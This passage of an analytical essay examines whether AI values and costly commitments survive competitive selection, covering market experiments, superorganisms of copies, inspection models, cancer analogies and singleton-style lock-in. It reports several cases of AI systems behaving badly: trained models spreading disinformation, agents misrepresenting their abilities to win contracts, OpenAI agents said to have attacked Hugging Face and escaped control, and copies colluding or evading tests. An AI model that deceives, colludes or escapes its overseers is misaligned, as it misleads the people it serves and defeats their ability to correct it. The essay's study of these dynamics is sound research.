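In the comparison group, the researchers removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this could have been chance, or it could mean that rewording tends to make prompts more careful. That tendency might explain part of the rise to 94 per cent, but it cannot explain the fall to 10 per cent.

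Accuracy had no price of its own in the token market, but it fell because it depended on something that did cost money. The two were strongly correlated across all 1,751 agents (*r* = 0.82). A costly commitment could disappear for the same reason. For example, if a lineage's honesty depends on checking its own reasoning at length, owners who only want cheaper answers might select against that honesty, even if they have nothing against it.

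The market was artificial in ways that made this easy. Customers paid for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, whereas many real customers would notice and leave. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this for work that people check, but point out that some work can't be checked and that people often don't check the rest. They tested one model, did not let the agents trade or communicate, and did not try a market that charged for both mistakes and tokens. Accuracy at arithmetic is a skill rather than a value, and these agents had no stable values that they were trying to preserve.

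### When cooperation survives

Cooperation has often done well when the same agents met repeatedly. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds and used the same scores as the earlier calculation about cooperating and cheating. Populations of 12 agents then evolved, with higher scorers more likely to reproduce, until only aggressive, cooperative or neutral agents remained.

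When the attitudes started in equal numbers and there were no mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. The aggressive attitude took over in at most 27 per cent of runs, less than the third expected by chance.

In the study's most alarming result, aggression won 77 per cent of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the strategies, eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, and each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. However, with that starting mix, aggression would win 67 per cent of the time by chance. It did worse than that for nine of the 12 combinations under the same conditions, and for all 12 when moves were not reversed.

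How much the cooperative strategies cooperated depended on the opponent. Those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 99 per cent of the time with one another, but only 30 per cent of the time with aggressive opponents. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that commitments survive if they reward partners and punish cheats.

The advantage of cooperation also shrank when the models could improve their strategies. Claude's aggressive agents at first earned 61 per cent as much as its cooperative ones, but 91 per cent as much after Claude had criticised and rewritten its own strategies. Many runs were decided by luck because the populations were only 12. Nobody knows whether cooperation would keep its lead against more skilful opponents.

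Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant with either a selfish or a collective attitude. After the assistants had played several games in groups of 4 or 64, each person looked at one other person's results. The higher the other person's payoff, the more likely the first was to copy their choice of model and attitude. Results were worse in the larger groups, where selfish assistants came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

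The payoffs in one of the games help explain why. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player receives two units, and if nobody does, each keeps one. But a contributor gets back only half of its unit in a group of four, and about a thirtieth in a group of 64. Players could also see only how many others had contributed, so they could not reward or punish anyone in particular. These conditions make it hard to use tit-for-tat strategies, which help two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

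This experiment combines selection and adaptation. The selfish assistants replaced the collective ones, but all 512 people stayed in the game, and some gave up a collective attitude because a neighbour was earning more. Willis and colleagues present it as a way to find where imitation would lead, without predicting how soon any real population would get there.

Current language models can also behave differently from what evolutionary calculations predict. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a mathematical model of selection predicted that higher stakes would lead to more cheating. It predicted this for all 80 combinations of settings, with agents that always cheat making up more than 90 per cent of the population at large stakes. When language models played, their combined results showed less cheating as stakes rose, mainly because of GPT and Grok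 models. Language models get their habits from training, so they may cooperate in situations where selection would favour cheats. These results do not show whether the habit would last if cheats also had more successors.

### Models that learned to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and post about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

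GPT-4o then compared new messages with the source material and flagged harmful ones. The table gives the share of messages flagged before and after training with the second method. It also gives the change in audience preference, where a gain of 5 points means that the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's 55 per cent of the time.

| Task | Behaviour flagged | Qwen | Llama | Gain in wins (Qwen, Llama) |
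|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | 0.5, 5.9 points |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 3.0, 4.9 points |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | 3.0, 4.9 points |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 7.5, 2.4 points |
| Social media | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | 7.5, 2.4 points |

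Harmful messages became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of these messages contained small invented details. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78.

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media. In absolute terms, Qwen went from about 17 flagged posts in 1,000 to about 48. Even if each of the extra posts had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, they would explain only about 3 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or falsehoods that GPT-4o missed. (When people checked 100 of its verdicts, they agreed with 88.)

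Llama's social media posts are the exception, because training made them both more popular and less likely to contain disinformation. The other increases depended partly on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, sex, education and income instead of life stories, populist rhetoric still rose by an average of 19 per cent of its starting level, and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

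The gains in popularity also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. But they judged only the descriptions and did not receive the products. Real customers can return a product that disappoints them, and customers and voters can consult other sources and punish a seller or candidate who misleads them, which might reduce the reward for deception. Each model went through its training data only once, so the experiment does not show whether, with more training, deception would have kept rising, levelled off or begun to lose votes.

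The experiment's only safeguard against deception was an instruction to be truthful. The researchers met a firmer restriction from OpenAI, whose system rejected the job when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through the company's service. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or for attention on social media.

Agents can also adapt by rewriting their own instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and revised their system prompts. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. No agent went out of business, so a lineage could lose its honesty this way without losing any members.

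### Does safety training make a model less capable?

If training a model to be safe makes it worse at its work, safety is a costly commitment in the sense used here. El and Zou cite a 2025 study by Kaczér and colleagues of ways to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned while a developer trains it for a narrower purpose. One defence, KL regularisation, penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. It reduced misalignment but also made the model perform worse, so a developer who left it out would have had a more capable product.

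The experiments on competing agents measure the disadvantage of good behavior less directly, and their results differ on whether there is one at all. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Cooperative agents earned more than aggressive ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in the arithmetic markets, the careful population used 443 tokens per question, nearly three times the careless population's 160. Whether that was a disadvantage depended entirely on whether anyone paid for correct answers.

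None of these figures can be used directly as *s* in the selection formula. That would require knowing how much more slowly the safer systems multiplied over many generations, which can't be calculated from a drop in a test score. A slightly less capable model might keep nearly all its users, or lose most of them if they always switch to the best model available.

### Pledges to pause

AI developers also compete, and they can give up a commitment without going out of business. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its AI systems if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections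 would set the pace. This is adaptation, because the same company made the commitment and then changed it. Its reason closely resembles the argument for deferral, which is that a developer who falls behind loses influence over what happens later.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for public release in October.

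Companies paused during these months despite intense competition, so competition did not make pausing impossible. But most of the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks, and OpenAI paused after incidents in which its own agents escaped its control. A company in that position may have good commercial and legal reasons to stop, whatever it has promised. The pledge that Anthropic dropped would have mattered most if stopping meant falling behind and no accident had yet given the company its own reason to stop.

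## Can copies hold one another to shared values?

Copies of one digital mind should find it easier than rival AI companies to rely on one another, because they start with the same values. If they could also detect and stop members that abandon the group's rules, they might keep a commitment that puts them at a competitive disadvantage, even without a world power to enforce it.

### Why copies are well placed to cooperate

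People who work together usually want different things. When an Egyptian pharaoh sent an army to conquer new land, he had to appoint a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself, and officials, who might keep the taxes they collected. Millidge uses this example to explain why no ancient empire grew to cover the world, even though each conquest supplied troops for the next. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general and stay in constant contact with it. But if each copy cares mainly about its own survival or happiness, it might betray the AI that sent it, just as a general might betray a pharaoh.

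Copies can also predict one another. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheated a cooperator scored 5 points, two cooperators scored 3 each, and two cheats scored 1 each. Suppose a cheated cooperator gets nothing, and two copies make the same choice with probability *q* because they reason alike. A copy can then expect 3*q* points if it cooperates and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) if it cheats. Cooperating does better if *q* is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent, even if the two never meet again. Decision theorists disagree about whether a mind should reason this way, since its choice does not cause the other copy's choice. Predicting others this way fails with variants, because a keeper that asks what it would do itself will expect a dropper to keep the commitment.

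Inspection can correct that mistake. Comparing two stored files shows at once whether anyone has altered one of them. A working mind is harder to check because it will differ from the original in everything it has learned since. Inspectors have to determine whether any of those differences affect its values. If any do, the group can reset the mind.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Competition might favour groups of copies that make full use of these advantages. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes groups of related brain emulations whose members are each willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. In a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

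People work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, distracted and bored. An owner could save an emulation at its most productive moment and start a fresh copy from that state for each short task. When the copy finished, the owner would delete it and reuse the hardware for another. Shulman thinks this could raise output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the owner could save the emulation again after it had studied the background, then use copies of that new state for each part of the work. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

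Training could bring larger gains, because improvements build on one another. A group could teach a million copies by different methods, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. The group could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most such changes would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments would be practical only if the group could discard the failures and reuse their hardware.

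Shulman argues many different beliefs could make a mind willing to live like this. Some people think, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On that view, deleting a copy and starting another from the previous night's backup may be no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other minds might put a cause above their own lives, as some soldiers do.

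Superorganisms could spread through market competition. If copying drove wages down to subsistence, even a modest gain in productivity would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Governments could forbid superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Shulman adds that such a country might be more willing to go to war. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Individuals who valued their own lives would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could use captured hardware to replace its losses in fewer than four doublings.

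In this argument, competition removes each mind's concern for its own survival. The group's shared aim could be almost anything, because the gains come from the members' willingness to sacrifice themselves. A group devoted to a religion could do as well as one devoted to mathematics, as long as neither aim slowed growth, and either might keep its aim for a very long time. But a group that gave away a tenth of its output would grow more slowly than an equally disciplined group that gave away nothing. Shulman also expects intense competition to push groups to adopt enhancements that risk insanity or a change of values. He suggests carefully selecting and testing the first emulations so that the groups descended from them start with humane values.

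In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson replied that sharing values has greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than Shulman assumes. Species and human organisations often enforce loyalty within a team or a firm, but much less across a nation or the world. Copies given different jobs would adapt to them, and there might be no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind. If a group used a single template for every job, the copy that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks contracts could secure most of the same gains. Before being created, an emulation could agree to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. But contracts need an enforcer, so this answer assumes an authority that Shulman's groups were meant to do without.

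### How much policing is enough?

Hanson also expects that finding and removing divergent values would be expensive. How expensive depends on how many droppers the inspectors have to catch, which a small addition to the earlier model can estimate. As before, keepers multiply by 1 − *s* times as much as unpoliced droppers, where *s* is the cost of the commitment. Let *d* be the share of its growth that a dropper can expect to lose in each generation through being caught. If inspectors find one dropper in 20 per generation and delete it, *d* is 5 per cent. The ratio of droppers to keepers then changes in each generation by a factor of:

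(1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*) ≈ 1 − (*d* − *s*)

The ratio falls whenever *d* is greater than *s*. If the commitment puts copies that keep it at a 1 per cent disadvantage, inspectors only have to catch slightly more than one dropper in 100 per generation. If *d* is smaller than *s*, policing delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. With the same 1 per cent disadvantage and a *d* of half a per cent, droppers would need about twice as long to take over as they would with no policing.

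Droppers never disappear completely, because a fraction *u* of keepers' copies lose the commitment in each generation. Their number settles where removals balance new arrivals:

*D*/*K* ≈ *u*/(*d* − *s*)

With *u* at one in a million, *d* at 5 per cent and *s* at 1 per cent, this comes to 25 droppers per million keepers. In a group of a billion, the number of droppers would stay at about 25,000. Biologists use the same kind of formula to work out how common a harmful mutation will be.

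This balance assumes droppers appear one at a time and enough keepers remain to catch them. If only keepers report droppers, *d* will fall as keepers become rarer. Suppose *d* is 5 per cent when nearly everyone is a keeper and shrinks in proportion to the keepers' share. With *s* at 1 per cent, policing works only while keepers make up more than a fifth of the group. An argument that persuaded 85 per cent of the copies to drop the commitment in one day would therefore end it, even if the group had coped with rare droppers for thousands of generations.

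### Who pays for inspection?

Inspection uses computing time that copies could have spent on growth. If the group takes this time equally from all its members, the whole group grows more slowly, but the balance between copies that keep the shared values and copies that drop them stays the same.

If inspection slows only the keepers' growth, by a further fraction *c*, policing works only when *d* is greater than *s* + *c*. In the example above, a *c* of 2 per cent would double the number of droppers to 50 per million, and a *c* of 4 per cent would make policing fail. Copies may also be tempted to keep the commitment but leave the inspecting to others. Copies that did so would outgrow the inspectors, inspections would become rarer and *d* would fall until droppers could spread. A superorganism can avoid this by starting every inspector from the same saved state and deleting each inspector after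 its shift, so that one that skips its work has no descendants.

False alarms are another drawback of inspections. Suppose the group inspects 5 per cent of its members in each generation, and the test wrongly condemns one in 1,000 of the loyal copies inspected. For every million copies in the group, it would condemn about 50 loyal ones and catch one or two droppers per generation. This would be intolerable for people, but a group of digital minds could restore the loyal copies from backups, and they would lose only what they had learned since the backups were made.

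### When selection favours passing the test

The most serious difficulty is that a copy that has dropped the shared values is removed only if it fails the test for them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered this problem while studying small self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

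Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. A mutant that copied quickly outside the tests therefore looked harmless.

He then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but the programs kept getting faster at copying themselves. Performing certain tasks sped up their copying, and some programs began to perform these tasks only part of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and those that passed could copy themselves faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by measuring how fast each lineage actually copied itself in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

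None of these programs could plan. Deletion left the mutants that happened to pass the test, and their descendants inherited the ability to pass. Even a very good test may therefore protect a commitment for only a limited time. In the earlier population of a billion minds, with *s* at 1 per cent and one copy in a million losing the commitment, droppers made up half the population after about 920 generations without policing. If inspectors remove 999 of every 1,000 kinds of dropper but always miss the other kind, undetectable droppers arise at a rate of one per billion copies and take over after about 1,600 generations. A second test that missed a different one in 1,000, independently of the first, would extend this to about 52,000 generations.

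Copies may find it hard to devise independent tests, because inspectors that share a template share its blind spots. They may also agree to break the rules together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents, nearly all running one model, did when they attacked Hugging Face. Copies will probably police only the departures from shared values that most of them object to.

Ofria's final remedy, watching what lineages do outside the test, is harder to evade, but it removed every program that grew faster than its ancestors, whatever the reason. A group of digital minds that did the same would discard its useful inventions along with its droppers.

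### Cancer as a variant that drops restraint

An animal's body is the closest natural equivalent to a group of copies. Its cells descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes. Most have to stop dividing, do a particular job and die when the body no longer needs them. Cancer develops when a cell gains mutations that free it from these limits, and its descendants multiply at the body's expense.

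In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) call this cheating, meaning that the cell breaks a shared rule and so gains an advantage over other cells. They do not suggest that the cell has a strategy. Complex bodies have evolved independently at least seven times, and the researchers found reports of cancer or similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and some algae.

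Bodies restrain cells in several ways. Overlapping checks control when a cell may divide, and a cell that starts multiplying at the wrong time may stop permanently or destroy itself. Immune cells search for abnormal ones. In blind mole rats, cells can release a protein that kills neighbouring cells, and researchers have kept these animals for over 50 years without seeing a spontaneous tumour.

The layout of the body also makes it harder for mutant cells to spread. The lining of the intestine consists of many tiny pits, and a few stem cells supply each pit with new cells. A mutant cell has to take over its own pit before it can spread beyond it. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that this could cut the effective size of the competing population by several orders of magnitude. A group of digital minds might divide itself into smaller populations in the same way, because a commitment that puts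 its holders at a competitive disadvantage is more likely to last in a small one.

Most animals begin life as a single cell. Variants that arose among the parent's other cells normally die with the parent, so each new body starts with nearly identical cells. A superorganism of digital copies can remove variants in a similar way by restarting all its members from one saved state. However, a mutation in an egg or sperm cell can pass to every cell of the offspring, and a flaw in the saved state would likewise appear in every copy.

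### How defences scale with size

If each cell has some chance of turning cancerous, a larger body should need better defences. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, estimates how much better from a standard formula for the lifetime risk of a cancer:

*p* = *C*(*ukT*)^*M*

*C* is the number of stem cells in the tissue, *u* is the chance of a given mutation at each division, *k* is the number of divisions a year, and *T* is the number of years. *M* is the number of separate mutations a cell needs before it becomes cancerous. The formula holds only when the risk is small.

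Nunney starts with the rock hyrax, a relative of the elephant that weighs about 3 kilograms, and assumes that bowel cancer requires four mutations, which gives the hyrax a 0.1 per cent risk during its reproductive life. With the same defences, a human would develop about 13 such cancers on average by age 55. Requiring 2.3 more mutations would bring the risk back down to 0.1 per cent. An elephant would need 3.6 more, or roughly two extra tumour-suppressor genes, because a cell must lose both inherited versions of each gene.

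Each added safeguard multiplies the protection, so a group that grows enormously needs only a few more. This works in cells because mutations disable each safeguard separately. Digital minds would get the same protection only if their safeguards also failed separately, but one persuasive argument might disable several at once.

Elephants have about 100 times as much cell mass as people, yet they don't die of cancer more often. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) examined records of 644 elephant deaths and estimated that cancer caused about 4.8 per cent of them, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of deaths in people. It suggested that this is partly explained by *TP53*, a gene whose protein can make a damaged cell destroy itself. Humans have one such gene, inherited from both parents, while African elephants have at least 20.

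Abegglen and colleagues measured how many extra white blood cells died when exposed to radiation. The figure was 14.6 per cent for elephant cells, 7.2 per cent for cells from healthy people, and 2.7 per cent for cells from people with one working version of the gene instead of two, whose lifetime risk of cancer is over 90 per cent. Cancer was thus less common where cells died more readily, though all the elephant cells in this comparison came from a single animal.

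Nunney doubts that elephants gained their 19 extra copies because the copies prevented cancer. Mutations have shortened 14 of them so much that they could code for at most 88 of the protein's roughly 390 building blocks. He found no sign that selection had preserved these fragments and concluded that most of the copies spread by chance. One or a few may still help prevent cancer. *How elephants beat cancer* reports that elephant cells need the extra copies for their stronger response to damage, and that mouse cells became more sensitive to damage when researchers added the same copies. The total of 20 copies is therefore a poor guide to how many layers of protection an elephant has.

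Researchers also dispute how well large animals suppress cancer. Butler, Baker and colleagues (*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, 2025) compared 263 species and found that larger ones do get more cancer. They estimate that an Asian elephant gets about as much as expected for an animal a tenth of its size. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (*Paradoxical indeed*, 2025) reply that this increase is tiny compared with what cell numbers predict. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, but they do not get thousands of times as much cancer. Both groups accept that large animals have evolved better control over their cells.

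*Towards a more robust comparative oncology* describes defences against cancer as using energy and competing with other vital functions, so bodies do not invest in unlimited protection. Evolution favours these defences mainly while an animal can still reproduce or care for its young, so a body has to suppress cancer only for years or decades, whereas lock-in requires control for millions of years.

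Over such periods, the animals themselves changed. The elephant's ancestor of about 60 million years ago was probably the size of a hyrax. Its descendants' cells kept cooperating, because a body whose cells did not cooperate would die, but the policing that preserved this cooperation did not stop the cells from coming to build a very different animal.

### Cancer in very large minds

Millidge thinks digital minds might combine as cells once did. If copies can exchange thoughts directly and trust one another's goals, the coordination problems that limit the size of firms and empires might almost vanish, and many minds could join into one much larger mind. Some members would then begin to reproduce for their own benefit, which he calls "mind cancer". The large mind would defend itself by keeping its members aligned. He presents all this as speculation, and suggests that minds might instead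 behave like slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then separate.

Millidge also points out that the speed of light limits how large a coherent mind can be. A mind that surrounded the Sun would need minutes for a thought that involved all of it. If it sent a colony to Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light years away, an exchange of messages would take almost nine years. Suppose the colony's members copied themselves once a day, one in a million had dropped a commitment, and keeping it put members at a 1 per cent disadvantage in each round of copying. Members without the commitment would be the majority in just under four years, before the parent mind could receive a report and send back an order. The colony would have to police itself, and its inspectors might drift too. He thinks a mind that expected its colonies to diverge might decide not to send them.

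### Rivals outside the group

Even perfect policing works only on a group's own members. Suppose a group spends 1 per cent of its growth on a commitment and another 1 per cent on inspectors, while a rival that starts out the same size spends nothing on either. After 200 generations, almost none of the group's members would have dropped the commitment, but the group would hold less than 2 per cent of the two groups' combined resources, and the commitment would have lost nearly all its influence on the world.

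*AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming an institution that already dominates its rivals. Shulman thought superorganisms might also police one another through joint teams of inspectors, but each group would have to agree to let the inspectors in.

Most rival groups would do some policing of their own members. A group whose members stole computing time from one another would waste much of its strength, as a body with unchecked tumours does, so competition between groups would favour those that prevented such theft. A group would therefore use inspectors to catch thieves and saboteurs, but it would have no competitive reason to use any to enforce a promise to outsiders.

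## Does lasting lock-in need a single world power?

A group of copies that polices its own members can still lose to a rival group that puts no resources into the commitment. One remedy is to have no rivals. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

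Bostrom's 2004 paper lists many forms a singleton could take, including a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine and a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a widely shared moral code would count, if it included provisions for its own stability and enforcement. A singleton could leave its inhabitants alone most of the time and step in only when something threatened its constitution. Because the definition is broad, a sufficiently strong agreement between rivals may also be a singleton.

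### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom sees two possible remedies if unregulated competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents, the minds that stay conscious and keep interests they pursue for their own sake. Society could stop fitness-maximising variants from arising, or it could change the conditions that make them fitter. He calls the first a non-starter because some variants would slip through and others would exist from the start.

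The second remedy has precedents, since laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect who prospers. A government could, for example, ban the outsourcing of mental functions. But a ban would lose the gains from outsourcing where it is most useful, so Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He would not try to eliminate every other kind of mind. Unconscious robots that owned property might even help eudaemonic agents by adding to the world's total resources.

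The two-type model of keepers and droppers shows how large such a tax would have to be. Suppose keepers' wealth grows 1 per cent more slowly per generation than droppers', and each type owns half the total. If the government took half a per cent of droppers' wealth each generation and gave it to keepers, both types' wealth would grow equally fast, and a higher tax would raise the keepers' share. In general, the keepers' share rises only if the tax exceeds the cost of the commitment multiplied by their current share of the wealth.

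The tax spreads the cost of the commitment without removing it. The country would still grow half a per cent more slowly than a similar country with no keepers. If keepers came to own everything, it would grow 1 per cent more slowly.

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution. A local power can manage selection among its own inhabitants, but unless its policies also maximise its output, it will lose ground to other powers. Powers that subsidised eudaemonic life would shrink, disappear or give up their subsidies, and some might do so as soon as they foresaw that rivals would overtake them. Subsidies would also slow a singleton's growth, but it would have no outside competitors to take advantage of that.

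Bostrom also considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive a general war for resources. Advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it. Rival coalitions would then compete for the support of unaffiliated minds, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on terms that it could never break. But the winning alliance would enforce basic laws on all its members, so it too would be a singleton, created through a destructive and dangerous war.

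### The dominant institution

*AGI and Lock-in* explains in more detail how a power without equals could stay in control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call such a power a dominant institution. They assume that it has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals, and will try to keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

Loyal agents could do every job the institution depends on, from commanding the army to generating electricity, so nobody else could harm it by refusing to work. Opponents could harm it only by acting against it, and it would have enough loyal agents to watch everyone. In 2022, renting chips that could probably match a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times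 the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the bill to about 7 per cent of that output.

A watcher may not understand what a digital mind more capable than itself is doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own.

Finnveden and his co-authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough. They name two things that the institution would need to control and a third that it might:

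- **Military capability.** Anyone who tried to build a force to match the institution's would be easy to detect. Anyone who tried to destroy it would have to destroy its backups all over the world. The main uncertainty is computer security, because one successful hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.
- **Escape.** A group that left for unclaimed parts of space could build a rival civilisation. This danger would probably end once the institution controlled every place worth reaching.
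- **Ideas, possibly.** Most dissent would be harmless, because loyal agents would do all the essential work. But the institution might have to suppress arguments that could corrupt those agents, or knowledge of how to build a superior kind of AI.

A large lead at the start would not be enough without these controls. If the institution had 99 per cent of the world's wealth but grew 1 per cent more slowly per generation than everyone else, it would lose its majority after about 460 generations.

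The institution would not need perfect control from the beginning. In Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per period, the leaders would have only about a 17 per cent chance of lasting the 17 periods needed to reach a million years. If it started at 10 per cent and halved each period, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

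### Could values become stable by default?

Finnveden and his co-authors use the dominant institution to show that stability is feasible in at least one case, without claiming that it is necessary. They suggest that the world's values might become stable with much less effort under a combination of four conditions, which they consider "not very unlikely":

1. Society has reached technological maturity, so no new inventions disrupt it.
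2. People no longer die of old age, so values change less between generations.
3. Anyone can cheaply give AI systems any goal, and the systems keep it.
4. AI systems are equally good at gaining resources and power whatever their final goals.

Only the fourth condition, decoupling, prevents selection between values. Under decoupling, an agent's values no longer affect how well it competes. Goals that an agent can postpone pursuing may meet this condition, so the four conditions together could preserve many final goals in a world of independent powers, even as rules of conduct that make agents less competitive disappeared.

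The first condition may even help selection. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that fast technological change protects practices that are a disadvantage in competition, because a practice that suits one level of technology has little time to spread before the next level changes what is advantageous. If invention stopped, the fittest practices would have as long as they needed to displace the rest.

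### Three conditions that could stop competitive pressure

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers died or had to move away or take up farming. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate worldwide to prevent this.

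Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage. If nothing else can prevent it, its probability is at least the probability that all three conditions will be absent. Someone who gave each condition a 50 per cent chance, assuming the others were absent, would have to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To bring this minimum below 1 per cent, they would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80 per cent. Assadi offers no estimates himself, and he notes that the final figure should be lower if humanity may go extinct or lose control to AI first. The calculation also leaves out values that help their holders compete, which would need no protection from competition.

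A world government could protect a commitment by banning practices that let others outgrow those who hold it. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though organisms and societies have grouped into larger units over time, from single cells to animals and from small bands to empires, which might suggest that a world government will come eventually. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. That would not happen if several countries accelerated together, and economic dominance might not be enough against nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but the gap in political influence is much smaller.

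### Agreements between rivals

People have managed shared resources without a central ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, and each fisher moved one spot along every day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Cheating was presumably easy to notice, because anyone in the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government.

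Digital minds could protect a costly commitment in a similar way. Suppose every power agreed to give away a tenth of its income and to fine any power that gave less. They would all grow more slowly, but none would fall behind the others. But the agreement would have to include everyone who could outgrow its members. Alanya's fishers could restrict licences, and digital minds would need a comparable way to stop outsiders from copying themselves without limit.

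Assadi gives two reasons why even rational rivals may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. The first is private information. A country may be unable to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without revealing details that would help an enemy destroy them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, might solve this problem.

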